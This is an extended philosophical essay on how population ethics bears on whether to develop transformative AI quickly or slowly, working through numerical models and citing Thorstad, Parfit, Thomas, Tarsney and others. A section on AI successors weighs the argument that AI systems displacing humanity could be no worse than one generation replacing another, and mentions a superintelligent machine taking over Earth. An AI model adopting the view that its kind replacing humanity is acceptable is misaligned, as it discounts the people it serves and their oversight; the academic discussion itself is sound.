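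The model also assumes that nothing else can destroy humanity during the wait, which favours the slow path. If the chance of such a catastrophe during a generation of waiting were above about 22%, launching now would be better, even with a very long future at stake.

### If the danger never passes

The launch model assumes that humanity is safe after a successful launch, which may be too optimistic. Suppose that every generation, before and after launch, also faces a hazard h from other causes. Leaving aside the launch risk, humanity can then expect 1/h generations, and waiting is worthwhile only if 1/h is greater than N*. With a hazard of 20%, humanity can expect five generations. That is enough to justify waiting a generation to cut the launch risk from 30% to 10%, for which N* is 3.5, but not from 20% to 10%, for which N* is 7.

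Thorstad's *High risk, low reward* makes the general argument that if existential risk is the same in every century, and people can reduce it only in their own, then halving the present century's risk is worth half a century of human life and eliminating it is worth one century. This holds whether the risk is 20% or 2% per century, because a higher risk leaves more danger to remove but a shorter expected future to save. At 20% per century, lowering the present century's risk by one percentage point is worth five years of human life, far less than the ten million years in Bostrom's calculation.

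The usual answer is that the danger is temporary. The astronomer Carl Sagan described a "time of perils" in which a civilisation has gained the power to destroy itself but not yet the wisdom to handle that power. The argument is that if humanity gets through this period, it may be safe for a very long time. Thorstad accepts that this would restore much of the value of caution if the period is short and the later risk very low. With a risk of 20% a century during the perils and 0.1% a century afterwards, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth 16 centuries of human life if the perils last two centuries, but less than half a century if they last twenty centuries.

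He compares two people who each have a 20% chance of dying every day. One faces this danger only for a weekend, so it makes sense to take great care. The other faces it for a year, will almost certainly die anyway, and might do better to enjoy the time left.

Thorstad finds the reasons for expecting safety weak. He argues that nobody has explained in detail how humanity would become wise enough, or how wisdom would reduce the risk so sharply. Settling other planets would protect people from asteroids, but a few colonists on Mars would be very unlikely to stop a superintelligent machine that had taken over the Earth. He gives more credit to Leopold Aschenbrenner's economic argument that richer societies will spend more on safety, though he doubts it too.

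In a footnote, however, he sets aside the possibility that AI itself could end the time of perils, for example by putting civilisation under a single authority able to manage the remaining risks. The launch model assumes some such outcome, so his criticisms do not test its main assumption, which nobody has shown to be true.

Permanent danger also reduces the benefit of speed. Thorstad argues against the claim that preventing extinction is astronomically more valuable than causes such as fighting poverty, which is a different question from whether to take a fast or a slow path. If the slow path lowers the hazard in every generation from 20% to 2%, as in the constant-risk model, then by his formula humanity gains 45 expected generations. He considers such a gain modest, and it is modest compared with trillions of lives, but it is large compared with the five generations expected in total on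 the fast path.

Short delays also remain easy to justify. A hazard of 20% per generation is about 0.9% a year. At that rate, with the launch model's welfare levels and a launch risk near 10%, a one-year delay is worthwhile if it lowers the launch risk by a little over 0.6 percentage points. At the same launch risk, the reduction would have to be more than two points under Bostrom's rule of thumb for people alive now, which assumes a death rate of 2.5% a year.

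There may be few future people for other reasons. In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, Thorstad (2023) criticises a later calculation by Bostrom, in which lowering the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point is worth a hundred million lives. The calculation assumes that humanity could last another billion years on Earth. To have even a one-in-a-hundred-million chance of lasting that long, humanity would have to keep the risk of extinction to about two in a million in every century, which no single generation can guarantee.

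Thorstad adds that estimates of the future population often describe how many people a planet could support, when they should describe how many are likely to be born. He cites a projection in which fertility settles at 1.66 births per woman and only another 20 to 30 billion people are ever born, even without a catastrophe. At the present rate of roughly 130 million births a year, that equals six to nine generations. The launch model's formula still works if N counts generations of today's size. Waiting a generation would still be worthwhile for a 20-point reduction in risk, where N* is 3.5, but not for a five-point reduction, where N* is 14.

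### If the population grows faster on the fast path

The strongest arithmetic for speed on the total view assumes that the population will grow. Suppose that on the fast path of the constant-risk model each generation is 1.3 times as large as the last, perhaps because AI makes it easier to support more people, while the population on the slow path stays the same. With each generation on the fast path, the chance of survival is multiplied by 0.8 and the population by 1.3, so expected welfare is multiplied by 0.8 × 1.3 = 1.04. On the slow path, expected welfare is multiplied by 0.98. The fast path starts ahead, 2 to 1, and its lead keeps growing.

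| Generations counted | Expected total, fast, growing population | Expected total, slow, steady population |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| 10 | 24.0 | 9.1 |
| 50 | 305.3 | 31.8 |
| No end date | no limit | 50 |

The rule that compares the ratio of welfare with the ratio of hazards assumed equal populations, so it no longer applies. *High risk, low reward* gives the general condition in an appendix: the expected total has no limit once the growth factor reaches 1/(1 − h), which is 1.25 for a hazard of 20%. With a growth factor of 1.2 per generation, the fast path's total would be 50, the same as the slow path's.

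But the hazard on the fast path is still 20% per generation. Humanity's chance of surviving 50 generations is therefore 0.8 to the fiftieth power, or about 1 in 70,000, compared with 36% on the slow path. If humanity did survive the fast path, its population would be about 500,000 times larger than today's, which is why such an unlikely outcome adds so much to the expected total. Nearly three quarters of the expected total of 305 comes from generations after the twenty-fifth, each of which has at most a 0.4% chance of ever living. There is about a five-in-six chance that the fast path ends before its actual total reaches 50.

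Someone who always maximises expected welfare has to accept these odds, but the total view doesn't require this rule. It ranks outcomes, and choosing between gambles requires a separate decision theory. Pettigrew (2022), in *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, points out that most people think it is permissible to take 30 units of a good for certain over a 50% chance of 100, even if every unit is worth the same. Decision theories that permit this give extra weight to bad outcomes, so they could favour the slow path in the growing-population case even though its expected total is lower.

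Risk aversion can also weaken the case for caution, though. Pettigrew argues that the worst outcome is a long future of misery, and that a sufficiently risk-averse person who accepts the total view might therefore prefer to hasten extinction. He leaves open whether this counts against risk aversion or against the total view. The constant-risk model does not include miserable futures. If it did, the slow path would make them more likely too, because it makes every kind of long future more likely.

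Like the fast path's gamble, some arguments for caution multiply a tiny probability by an enormous future, including the one about a millionth of a percentage point. It would be inconsistent to accept those arguments and reject the gamble only because a 1 in 70,000 chance is too small to matter. The original launch model avoids this problem because its 20-point gap in risk yields a benefit within a century.

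A better reply is that populations cannot grow without limit. *High risk, low reward* makes a similar point about wealth. If income per person grew at 2.1% a year, it would exceed 10¹⁰⁰ dollars within 110 centuries. Suppose instead that both populations eventually reach the same limit of 100 times today's population. The fast path reaches it in the nineteenth generation, and its expected total is about 69. The slow path stays at today's size for 50 generations and then reaches the limit. Its expected total is about 1,850, because it has a good chance of surviving to reach the limit and can then expect another 50 generations there.

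A higher limit widens the slow path's lead. With a limit of a million times today's population, the totals are about 420 on the fast path and 18 million on the slow path. The case for speed requires the slow path's population to stay small permanently. If that population never grew, the fast path would have the higher total with either limit, by 69 to 50 or by 420 to 50. Permanent stagnation is a serious possibility on current demographic projections, but it needs a separate argument, because a path that brings the same technology later should eventually be able to support just as many people.

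### If AI successors have welfare

In both small models, nobody's welfare counts after a catastrophe. That would be right for an asteroid that killed everything, but AI systems that displaced humanity could carry on civilisation and spread it. If they had welfare, it would count under the total view exactly as human welfare does. Human extinction would still be terrible for the people who died, but there would be welfare to count afterwards. On this argument, the usual case for delay rests on a preference for the human species that is not part of the total view, and AI replacing humanity is comparable to one human generation replacing another.

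The launch model can include such successors. Suppose a failed launch still gives the living generation 0, but AI systems then replace humanity and have a total welfare of s in each later generation. Launching now carries a higher risk of failure than launching later, so it makes these successors more likely.

| Welfare of AI successors per generation | Waiting is ahead from |
|---|---|
| −5 | the third generation |
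| 0 | the fourth |
| 2.5 | the seventh |
| 4 | the sixteenth |
| 5 | never |

If successors' welfare were 5, they would do as well as people do after a successful launch. Total welfare from the third generation on would then be the same whether people or successors inherited the future, and launching now would give the higher total because of the first generation's gains. If successors' welfare is anything below 5, waiting gives the higher total over some time horizon.

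Much then depends on how much welfare we expect the successors to have. Defenders of the argument say that nobody knows whether an AI civilisation would contain more or less welfare than a human one, so there is no reason to assume that it would contain less. But this uncertainty is consistent with different expected values. If welfare of 5 and −5 are equally likely, the expected value is 0, and the successors make no difference to the comparison. If there is an even chance that they feel nothing and an even chance that they reach 5, the expected value is 2.5, and waiting is better from the seventh generation. We can treat the two futures as equal only if we expect the successors to do as well, on average, as people would after a success.

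There are reasons to expect less welfare from AI successors. They might not be conscious, or they might pursue goals unrelated to anyone's welfare, including their own. A successful launch could also lead to a civilisation in which both people and AI systems flourish, and the successors would have to match that future. None of these reasons is conclusive, and the successors might also be happier or far more numerous than people.

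If s were above 5, the total view would rank a failed launch above a successful one, apart from the deaths of the people alive at the time. Thorstad observes that digital minds designed to value expansion might be much more likely than humans to fill the space available to them. People who want a very large future population might then put the development and safety of those minds ahead of human safety. He leaves readers to decide what follows, and some will see this as a reason to reject the total view. Those who keep the view have to base their case for caution on evidence about what AI systems would be like, because human extinction would not necessarily end welfare.

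### Effects too distant to predict

Calculations over many generations also assume that present choices have predictable effects on people who will live centuries from now. Philosophers call doubt about this assumption "cluelessness". In Thorstad's example, a driver might happen to run over the future founder of a world government or her chief opponent, and the government might have been a bad one.

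Preventing extinction seems to be an exception. Ord gives three reasons why its effects do not fade over time: the catastrophe could happen in our time, nobody could recover from it, and people can act to prevent it. Someone who prevents it doesn't need to know what later generations will do, only that their lives will be good on balance.

Thorstad doubts that this removes the problem. His corrections to earlier calculations changed some results by several orders of magnitude. If researchers overlooked that much, they have probably overlooked other things, and the estimates could still be wrong.

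One response is to count only effects that people can foresee with some confidence. But this can favor one path over the other, since speed wins in the launch model if only three generations count. Another response is to treat the length of the future as uncertain. Both totals in the launch model rise linearly with N, so only the average of N matters. If there were a 90% chance that the future lasts three generations and a 10% chance that it lasts a hundred, the average would be 12.7, and waiting would win easily. It would win because of the unlikely longer future, though a 10% chance is still far greater than 1 in 70,000.

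Uncertainty about how a delay affects the launch risk is harder to resolve by taking an average. If a delay is as likely to raise the risk as to lower it, and by the same amount, the expected gap p − q is zero and delaying never makes up for the welfare lost by waiting. A long future multiplies the benefit of lowering the risk and the harm of raising it by the same amount. On the total view, it is therefore especially harmful to be wrong about whether slowing down makes the launch safer.

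## Judging each path by how well its own people fare

Defenders of the fast path can reject the total view and hold that a path is good if the people who live on it live well, however many there are. People usually judge countries this way, by how healthy, rich and happy the residents are. Few would say that a country does better merely by having more residents.

In the constant-risk model, every life has welfare 2 on the fast path and 1 on the slow path, so it is hard to identify anyone for whom the fast path is worse.

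This argument covers people alive now and any of their descendants who come to exist, whereas Bostrom's covers only people alive now. On the average view, it favors the fast path by 2 to 1, even though the slow path has five times the expected total welfare.

Broome's *Counting the Cost of Global Warming* (1992) argues that the total and average views differ most about extinction. On the total view, even a slight chance of extinction may dominate a decision about the climate. On at least some versions of the average view, Broome writes, extinction "might not be a very bad thing at all", because it might hardly change the average welfare of the people who do live.

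### People who never exist

The result of 2 against 1 doesn't depend on the hazard. If the chance of catastrophe on the fast path were 99% per generation, everyone on it would still have welfare 2. The average view would favour the fast path even if the present generation were certain to be the last. So in this model, the average view gives no reason to think that a hazard of 20% is low enough.

Defenders can reply that this is the point of an average, since people who never exist have no welfare, good or bad. The total view also has an awkward consequence. It would favor the slow path even if welfare there were only 0.21, because the expected total would be 10.5 against the fast path's 10, although lives on the fast path would be nearly ten times as good. The extreme version of this is the Repugnant Conclusion, which holds that for any population of excellent lives, some much larger population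 of lives barely worth living would be better. Mogensen (2023), in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, notes that many people find this very hard to accept.

The average view avoids the Repugnant Conclusion by giving population size no weight, which is more than the objection requires. It ranks one person at welfare 100 above a hundred people at 99, an example discussed in Thomas (2016), *Topics in Population Ethics*. On compromise theories called variable value views, extra lives add value, but each adds less than the one before. One formula that Thomas cites multiplies average welfare by 1 − 0.9ⁿ, where n is the number of people. If n counts generations instead, a fast path of exactly five generations scores 0.82 and a slow path of fifty scores 0.99. Someone can therefore hold that the value of adding lives is limited and still prefer the slow path.

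### A choice that includes the risk of never existing

A thought experiment called the veil of ignorance gives the average view a firmer basis. Someone must choose between two worlds without knowing which person they will be. If they have an equal chance of being anyone who exists, their expected welfare in each world equals that world's average welfare, so they should choose the world with the higher average. John Rawls, who coined the phrase, agreed that the veil supports the average view over the total view. Thomas recounts Gregory Kavka's objection that a chooser who is certain to exist will neglect the interests of people who might not exist.

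Thomas derives a version of the veil from three principles:

- It doesn't matter which person has which level of welfare, only how many people have each level.
- Two options are equally good if every person has the same chances of the same levels of welfare in both.
- If everyone is sure to share the same fate, the better option is the one that offers each person the better prospect.

Together, these principles imply that one distribution of welfare is better than another exactly when an equal chance of each place in the first would be better for a single individual than an equal chance of each place in the second. People who value fairness, equality or priority for the worse off for its own sake may reject some of these principles. The principles do not settle how good or bad a chance of never existing is for that individual.

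The choice between the two paths depends on the answer. Suppose the fast path lasts five generations and the slow path fifty, and the individual has an equal chance of landing in any of fifty places. On the slow path, every place holds a life at welfare 1. On the fast path, five places each hold a life at welfare 2, and the other forty-five are empty.

| How to treat a chance of not existing | Fast path | Slow path | View that results |
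|---|---|---|---|
| Count non-existence as welfare 0 | 0.2 | 1 | Total |
| Count non-existence as welfare 0.89 | 1 | 1 | Critical-level |
| Ignore it and look only at cases where the individual exists | 2 | 1 | Average |
| Treat non-existence as impossible to compare with any life | no ranking | no ranking | None |

Treating non-existence as incomparable would make nearly all decisions about the future impossible to rank, though it may seem the most natural response. Two options would be incomparable whenever they differed even slightly in expected population. Thomas imagines a vitamin that a woman could take early in pregnancy. If she takes it, the child has a 95% chance of existing and would have a very happy life. If she doesn't, the chance is 95.01%, but the life would be mediocre. The view implies that neither choice is better for the child, which is very hard to believe.

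Another of his cases supports the average view. Someone has a frozen embryo that would develop into a girl called Jill. They can either ensure that she exists with welfare 6 or flip a coin, in which case she exists with welfare 10 on heads and never exists on tails. If non-existence counts as 0, the coin flip is worth 5 to Jill, so the certain life is better for her. But Thomas and many others have the intuition that the coin flip is better for her. The fifth generation in the constant-risk model is in a similar position. It has a 41% chance of existing at welfare 2 on the fast path and a 92% chance of existing at welfare 1 on the slow path. If non-existence counts as 0, the fast path is worth 0.82 to that generation and the slow path 0.92, so the slow path is better for it. On the intuition about Jill, the fast path is better for it.

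Thomas nevertheless considers the average view unacceptable, and he presents the conflict as a dilemma for people who think that a life can't be better or worse than non-existence. One way out is to say that a happy life is not better for Jill than never existing, but that a world in which she lives it is better. Thomas argues that people who take this position should accept a form of critical-level view. They can agree that nobody is worse off on the fast path and still call it the worse path, because an outcome can be worse without being worse for anyone.

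### When catastrophe harms the living

In the constant-risk model, catastrophe never lowers the welfare of anyone who exists. In the growing-risk model, whose numbers are also invented, catastrophe strikes during people's lives. A generation on the fast path has welfare 2 if it escapes catastrophe. If it doesn't, it has welfare 0 and no generation follows it. The chance of catastrophe is 5% for the first generation, 20% for the second and 60% for every later one. On the slow path, every generation has welfare 1, with no risk of catastrophe.

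| Generation | Hazard, fast | Chance that it exists, fast | Expected welfare if it exists, fast | Expected total so far, fast | Total so far, slow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 100% | 1.9 | 1.90 | 1 |
| 2 | 20% | 95% | 1.6 | 3.42 | 2 |
| 3 | 60% | 76% | 0.8 | 4.03 | 3 |
| 4 | 60% | 30% | 0.8 | 4.27 | 4 |
| 5 | 60% | 12% | 0.8 | 4.37 | 5 |
| No end date | 60% | | 0.8 | 4.43 | no limit |

The fast path has the higher expected total if only the first four generations count, and the slow path does once the fifth is included. But from the third generation on, the people who do exist on the fast path can now also expect less welfare than their counterparts on the slow path, 0.8 against 1. If the claim that people live better on the fast path is about each generation, it is false for every generation after the second.

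The claim is still true if it refers to people on average. One way to calculate an average when the number of generations is uncertain is to divide the expected total by the expected number of generations. On the fast path, the expected number of generations is 1 + 0.95 + 0.76/0.6, or about 3.2. Dividing the expected total of 4.43 by this number gives an average of about 1.38, compared with 1 on the slow path.

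This ratio weights each generation by its chance of existing, so the first two generations have 61% of the weight. The 60% hazard makes life worse for later generations, but it also makes them less likely to exist, so their low welfare affects the ratio less. Even if the third generation were certain to suffer catastrophe, the ratio would be about 1.26 and the fast path would still be ahead. A policy certain to end humanity within three generations would rank above permanent safety because the people before the end lived well.

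The slow path is better if each path is judged by its worst-off generation. A hazard of 60% in every generation makes catastrophe certain eventually, so some generation on the fast path has 0, while nobody on the slow path has less than 1. Rawls favoured a rule of this kind, maximin, which ranks distributions by the welfare of the worst-off person. The economist John Harsanyi and others criticised it as extremely cautious, because under maximin no gain for anyone else can make up for the smallest loss to the worst-off person. Maximin also gives no weight to people who never exist, so in the constant-risk model, where the worst-off generation has 2 on the fast path and 1 on the slow path, it ranks the fast path higher at any hazard.

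Prioritarianism is a milder way of favouring the badly off. Mogensen describes a version that adds up a value for each life that rises more and more slowly as welfare increases. If that value is the square root of welfare, the fast path's expected total in the constant-risk model falls from 10 to about 7.1, while the slow path's stays at 50. The slow path's lead grows because its people have lower welfare, so their lives get more priority.

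### An expected average

An expected average weights the average welfare in each possible history by that history's probability. This is not the same as dividing expected total welfare by the expected number of people. In the growing-risk model, the expected average on the fast path is about 1.27, so the fast path is better by both methods. In the launch model, the two methods rank the paths differently.

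In an example with up to ten generations, launching now has a 30% risk of failure and launching a generation later has a 10% risk. If the launch happens now, there is a 70% chance that everyone has welfare 5 and a 30% chance that the only generation has 0, so the expected average is 3.5. If it happens later and succeeds, one generation has 1 and nine have 5, an average of 4.6. If it fails, one generation has 1 and one has 0, an average of 0.5. The expected average with a later launch is 0.9 × 4.6 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 4.19, so the average view favours the slow path. Like the total view, it does so for any future of four or more generations.

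The slow path wins because its people eventually become as well off as those on the fast path. If people on the slow path stayed at welfare 1 for ever, the average view would favour launching now by 3.5 to 1. Its support for speed in the other two models therefore comes largely from the assumption that the slow path never brings the benefits of the fast one.

Dividing expected total welfare by the expected number of generations reverses the verdict and favors launching now. Launching now gives 35 over 7.3 generations, or 4.79, while launching later gives 41.5 over 9.2, or 4.51. A failed launch now has a 30% probability but about 4% of the weight in its ratio, because it leaves only one generation.

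| Measure | Constant-risk, fast / slow | Growing-risk, fast / slow | Launch with ten generations, now / later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected total | 10 / 50 | 4.43 / no limit | 35 / 41.5 |
| Expected average | 2 / 1 | 1.27 / 1 | 3.5 / 4.19 |
| Expected total over expected number | 2 / 1 | 1.38 / 1 | 4.79 / 4.51 |
| Expected welfare of the worst-off generation | 2 / 1 | 0 / 1 | 3.5 / 0.9 |

Thomas prefers the ratio, which he calls veiled average utilitarianism, because expected averages can rank gambles badly. Suppose one coin flip creates ninety-nine people at welfare 10 on heads, or one person at −20 on tails. A second flip creates ninety-nine people at −20 on heads, or one person at 10 on tails. Both have an expected average of −5, although almost anyone would prefer the chance of ninety-nine happy people to the chance of ninety-nine miserable ones. The ratio is 9.7 for the first flip and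 −19.7 for the second.

Thomas acknowledges that the ratio breaks a standard axiom of decision theory, which says that mixing each of two options with the same chance of the same third outcome should never change which is better. The coin example is also awkward support for an average view, since it depends on the thought that ninety-nine people matter more than one. A strict defender of averages might accept that the two coin flips are equally good. Anyone who can't accept this already cares about the number of people, and so has less reason to ignore population size when choosing between five generations and fifty.

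### How good a life has to be

On the critical-level view with the level set at c, the fast path in the constant-risk model is worth 5 × (2 − c) and the slow path 50 × (1 − c). The two are equal when c = 40/45, or about 0.89, and the fast path is better when c is higher. This threshold is the average welfare added by each extra generation, since the slow path has 40 more units of welfare than the fast path and 45 more expected generations. It is also the value of non-existence at which the two paths were equal behind the veil.

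A critical level that high is hard to defend in this model. If c were 1.5, the slow path would be worth −25, so fifty generations of people who were glad to be alive would be worse than no people. If c were 3, the fast path would be worth −5 and the slow path −100, and the fast path's early end would count in its favour.

In the launch model with ten generations, a similar calculation gives a threshold of about 3.4, more than three times the welfare of people before the launch. Few people who think today's lives make the world better could set the critical level that high. The critical-level view therefore supports speed much less readily when the slow path eventually catches up.

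Mogensen explains that philosophers have adopted a positive critical level partly to avoid the Repugnant Conclusion. With such a level, adding a huge population of lives barely worth living makes the world worse. He warns that if the level is high enough to avoid the conclusion, the lives of most wild animals, and possibly of many people now alive, would fall below it.

A positive critical level could also count against the fast path. Mogensen discusses economist Robin Hanson's imagined future, in which computer emulations of human minds do nearly all work, mostly through copies that exist for minutes or hours. Even if these lives were pleasant, each would contain little welfare. A vast number of them could be very good on the total view, but would be a catastrophe with a positive critical level. Assigning 2 to each life on the fast path assumes that lives there are long and rich.

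### Counting the dead

All the averages so far begin with the present generation, but the average view covers everyone who ever lives, including people who have already died. *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds* (Tarsney and Thomas, 2024) cites estimates that around 100 billion humans have ever lived, while fewer than 10 billion are alive today. Past people therefore amount to roughly ten generations of today's size.

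Let p be their average welfare. In the constant-risk model, dividing the expected total by the expected number now gives

Fast path: (10p + 10) / (10 + 5)

Slow path: (10p + 50) / (10 + 50)

The fast path scores higher only if p is above one third. With p at 0.5, the fast path scores 1.00 and the slow path 0.92. With p at 0.2, the scores are 0.80 and 0.87. Using an expected average gives a slightly lower threshold, about 0.31. How much risk to take with AI therefore depends partly on the welfare of medieval farmers, and the better their lives were, the stronger the case for the fast path. If their lives were poor, a long future at welfare 1 raises the average of all history more than a short future at welfare 2.

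The threshold rises as the past population grows:

| Past generations counted | Speed wins if their average welfare was above |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.33 |
| 20 | 0.61 |
| 100 | 0.83 |
| 1,000 | 0.88 |
| no limit | 0.89 |

The limit is the critical level at which the two paths were equal, and this is no coincidence. Suppose that a very large group has average welfare c, and a choice adds some new people. The overall average changes by

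(total welfare of the new people − c × their number) / (everyone, old and new).

If the old group is large enough, the denominator is almost the same whichever path the world takes, so the ranking depends on the numerator, which is the formula for the critical-level view. Tarsney and Thomas prove more generally that when enough people are unaffected by a choice, the average view agrees with a critical-level view whose critical level is the average welfare of those people.

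Including animals makes the unaffected population far larger. By their conservative estimate, at least 6.6 × 10¹⁷ mammals have lived since the dinosaurs died out. When animals are weighted by lifespan and by number of neurons in the cortex, their total is still around 10¹³, equivalent to about a thousand human generations of today's size.

They show how this affects the average view with an example. There are 10 billion people alive, at welfare 1, and 10¹⁷ future people, at welfare 2, will exist only if humanity avoids a catastrophe that has a 50% chance of happening. Suppose living people could lower that chance by a hundredth of a percentage point. If nobody else had ever lived, doing so would be worth sacrificing 0.02% of their welfare. With 10¹³ past lives at an average welfare of 0, it would be worth sacrificing about 40%. With 10²⁰ past lives, close to a low estimate for all vertebrates,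 it would be worth sacrificing the same 40% to lower the risk by about two millionths of a percentage point. Broome's remark that extinction might not matter much on the average view therefore holds only for versions of that view that leave out most of the creatures that have lived.

The result then depends on how well those creatures lived. Tarsney and Thomas think their average welfare is probably close to zero if most were small wild animals, which live briefly and often die in infancy. That is far below 0.89, so the average view would favour the slow path in the constant-risk model. Nobody has evidence about advanced civilisations beyond human reach, but if the universe contains many and their members typically have welfare above 0.89, the average view would favour the fast path.

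On the average view, if average welfare were below zero, adding bad lives could improve the world, provided they were less bad than the average. Derek Parfit imagines a world in which tyrants torment most people, and any children those people have would suffer slightly less than their parents. The average view implies that it would be better to have the children. Most philosophers who work on the subject consider this absurd. When Mogensen and colleagues surveyed other people, respondents tended to agree in the abstract that creating such lives is undesirable. But when comparing concrete populations, they tended to approve of adding people with bad lives if this raised the average.

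Defenders of the average view could object that the long dead should not count, and include only people whom a present choice can still affect. This restores the comparison of 2 against 1. Tarsney and Thomas reply that it is much harder to justify improving the average of part of history than improving the world. They also show that two people who follow the restricted rule at different times can work against each other. In their example, the earlier person creates someone with a bad life in order to lower the average that the later person considers. The later person then creates three happy people instead of one slightly happier person. Both would have preferred the three happy people without the bad life.

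They add that most choices leave nearly all wild animals and most living people unaffected, so a large background population would remain even if only the future counted. This reply is weaker for a choice about transformative AI, which could change almost every life on Earth.

The objection is more damaging to the average view if it rests on the principle that people whom a choice cannot affect should never influence that choice. This principle excludes the dead, distant civilisations, and anyone in the future whose life would be the same on both paths. Thomas shows that, combined with impartiality between people and the standard theory of choice under risk, it leads to the critical-level view, of which the total view is the case where the level is zero. Someone who excludes medieval farmers on this principle can't use the average of 2 against 1 to defend the fast path, because the principle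 also rules out ranking the paths by averages.

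## What later generations could object to

Someone who distrusts both total and average welfare as measures can still object that the fast path is unfair. Early generations enjoy the benefits of transformative AI, while later ones live with the danger and had no say in the decision. In the growing-risk model, the first generation has an expected welfare of 1.9, while the third, if it exists, faces a 60% chance of catastrophe and has an expected welfare of 0.8.

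Later people could lose out from a catastrophe in two ways. They might die in it or spend their lives under the threat of it, or it might happen before their time, so that they never exist. Only people who exist can complain, so an objection that holds for people in danger may not hold for people who are never born.

### A technology that each generation can try

Pitsuwan (2022), in *Intergenerational Experimentation and Catastrophic Risk*, models the conflict as a game between generations and gives AI as one example. Each generation lives for two periods, so a young and an old generation are always alive together. The young choose between a safe technology and a risky one that gives them an extra benefit s. Nobody knows whether the risky technology is harmless or dangerous. If it is dangerous, each use has a probability λ of causing a catastrophe in which everyone then alive suffers a loss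 of 1. Since λ is greater than s, people who knew the technology was dangerous would never use it.

Let p be the probability that the technology is dangerous. In the present period alone, the young gain from using it if s > pλ. The old face the same expected loss but get none of the benefit, so the two generations together gain only if s > 2pλ.

If p is 30%, and s and λ have invented values of 0.2 and 0.5, using the technology has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe. The young gain 0.2 − 0.15 = 0.05 on average and the old lose 0.15. The young go ahead even though the living as a whole lose, because only the young benefit while the old share the risk.

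The same selfishness can lead to too little use. Each use without a catastrophe is evidence that the technology is harmless. If p starts at 40%, one such use lowers it to 25%. If p is 50%, the young would lose 0.05 on average by using the technology, so they have reason not to. But if it is harmless, every later generation could have gained 0.2 from it, and if it is dangerous, a catastrophe would probably reveal this within a few generations and people would stop. A planner who cared about all generations might therefore want someone to test it. The young have no reason to take that risk so that others can learn from it. They may also fear that a success would encourage the next generation to use the technology when they themselves are old and exposed.

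Expectations can also encourage use. If the young think the next generation will use the technology regardless, they may as well take the benefit first. The game therefore has many equilibria, which are patterns of behaviour that no generation gains by departing from. In each, people use the technology if p is below some cut-off. The table applies Pitsuwan's formulas to the invented values. The best cut-off maximises the sum of all generations' payoffs, with later payoffs discounted.

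| Weight of each period relative to the one before | Generations' cut-offs, temporary damage | Best cut-off, temporary damage | Generations' cut-offs, permanent damage | Best cut-off, permanent damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 32–53% | 27% | 23–32% | 14% |
| 0.9 | 28–73% | 58% | 17–28% | 10% |
| 0.99 | 27–79% | 93% | 16–27% | 9% |

If the damage is temporary, generations use the technology too readily when the future has little weight, and too rarely when it has nearly full weight, because the value of learning then matters most. At weights in between, selfish generations can happen to choose what the planner would, though Pitsuwan warns that this result disappears in many variations of the model.

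If the damage is permanent, a catastrophe that the young cause harms them again in old age. This makes them more careful, but they still ignore the harm to everyone born later. Pitsuwan's formulas imply that every equilibrium in this case involves too much use, whatever the values of s, λ and the discount.

Giving the old some power makes decisions more cautious, because a catastrophe would harm them and they get none of the technology's benefit. Pitsuwan finds that when the damage is temporary, giving the old less than half of the power can correct excessive use, while giving them an equal share leads to too little use. When the damage is permanent, giving the old power would also reduce excessive use, but they would be protecting only themselves. Most of the victims are not yet alive, so they have no vote however power is divided among the living.

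The model may overstate the conflict because it assumes that each generation's benefit ends with that generation, whereas a cure discovered with AI would also help people born later. It also covers only one of the two losses, because even a permanent catastrophe in the model lowers the welfare of later generations without preventing them from existing.

### People who owe their existence to the pace of development

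The pace of AI development would affect which people are born, but Pitsuwan treats later generations as the same people whatever earlier ones do. This creates the non-identity problem, which concerns lives that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nonidentity Problem* describes as worth having but unavoidably flawed. The people who live them could not have had better lives, because without the flaw they would not have existed.

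Parfit's *Energy Policy and the Further Future* introduces the problem with two cases. In one, a lazy technician fails to check a tank of nuclear waste, and a leak two centuries later kills and injures thousands. The same people would have lived if he had checked it, so his laziness is worse for them. In the other, a community chooses a risky energy policy that raises living standards for two centuries and then causes a similar catastrophe. But this policy also affects whom people marry and when they conceive, and a child conceived in a different month would be a different child. His example is the British miners' strike of 1974, which ended television an hour early and so affected the timing of thousands of conceptions. After two centuries, nobody alive would have existed under the safe policy. If the victims' lives are worth living overall, the risky policy was not worse for any of them.

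Transformative AI would change work, incomes and health far more than an energy policy, so the two paths would soon contain different people. Members of the third generation on the fast path have an expected welfare of 0.8, compared with 1 on the slow path. But on the slow path they would never have lived, and other people would have had the higher welfare. Even those struck by catastrophe on the fast path have a welfare of 0, which is no worse than neutral.

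A victim is even harder to identify if catastrophe only prevents births, as in the constant-risk model, where nobody who lives on the fast path has grounds for complaint.

The non-identity problem also means that the person-affecting view protects later generations less than it seems to. Most children born next year will exist whether AI develops quickly or slowly, but this is true of fewer of those born in each later decade. In the long run, the view therefore protects hardly anyone beyond the existing people whose interests Bostrom considers.

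### Danger without a worse-off victim

Parfit responds that a choice can be wrong even if it is worse for nobody. He imagines two medical programmes, only one of which can be funded. The first treats pregnant women for a condition that would handicap their children. The second identifies women with a temporary condition that would handicap any child they conceived now, and advises them to wait two months. Each would lead to 1,000 more healthy children a year. Without the first programme, particular children are worse off than they could have been, but the second is different because waiting would lead to different children being born, so cancelling it makes no particular child worse off. Parfit is inclined to think the programmes equally worthwhile, though he knows people who disagree.

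If he is right, the third generation's poor prospects count against the fast path just as they would if the same people lived on both paths. But both medical programmes produce the same number of children, so the comparison can't guide a choice between some people existing and none.

Other philosophers prefer what Katz calls narrow person-affecting principles, on which an act is wrong because it harms or wrongs an identifiable person, who then has a personal complaint. She might complain about how others treated her even if she is no worse off. A driver who speeds past a child and just misses her has wronged her, although she is unhurt. Similarly, people living with a danger that their ancestors created for a modest gain might complain about the risk itself, whether or not disaster strikes. Thornley mentions two related proposals in *A Non-Identity Dilemma for Person-Affecting Views*. James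 Woodward proposes that creating someone with a bad start can violate her rights, and Seana Shiffrin proposes that it can illegitimately impose harm on her to benefit her.

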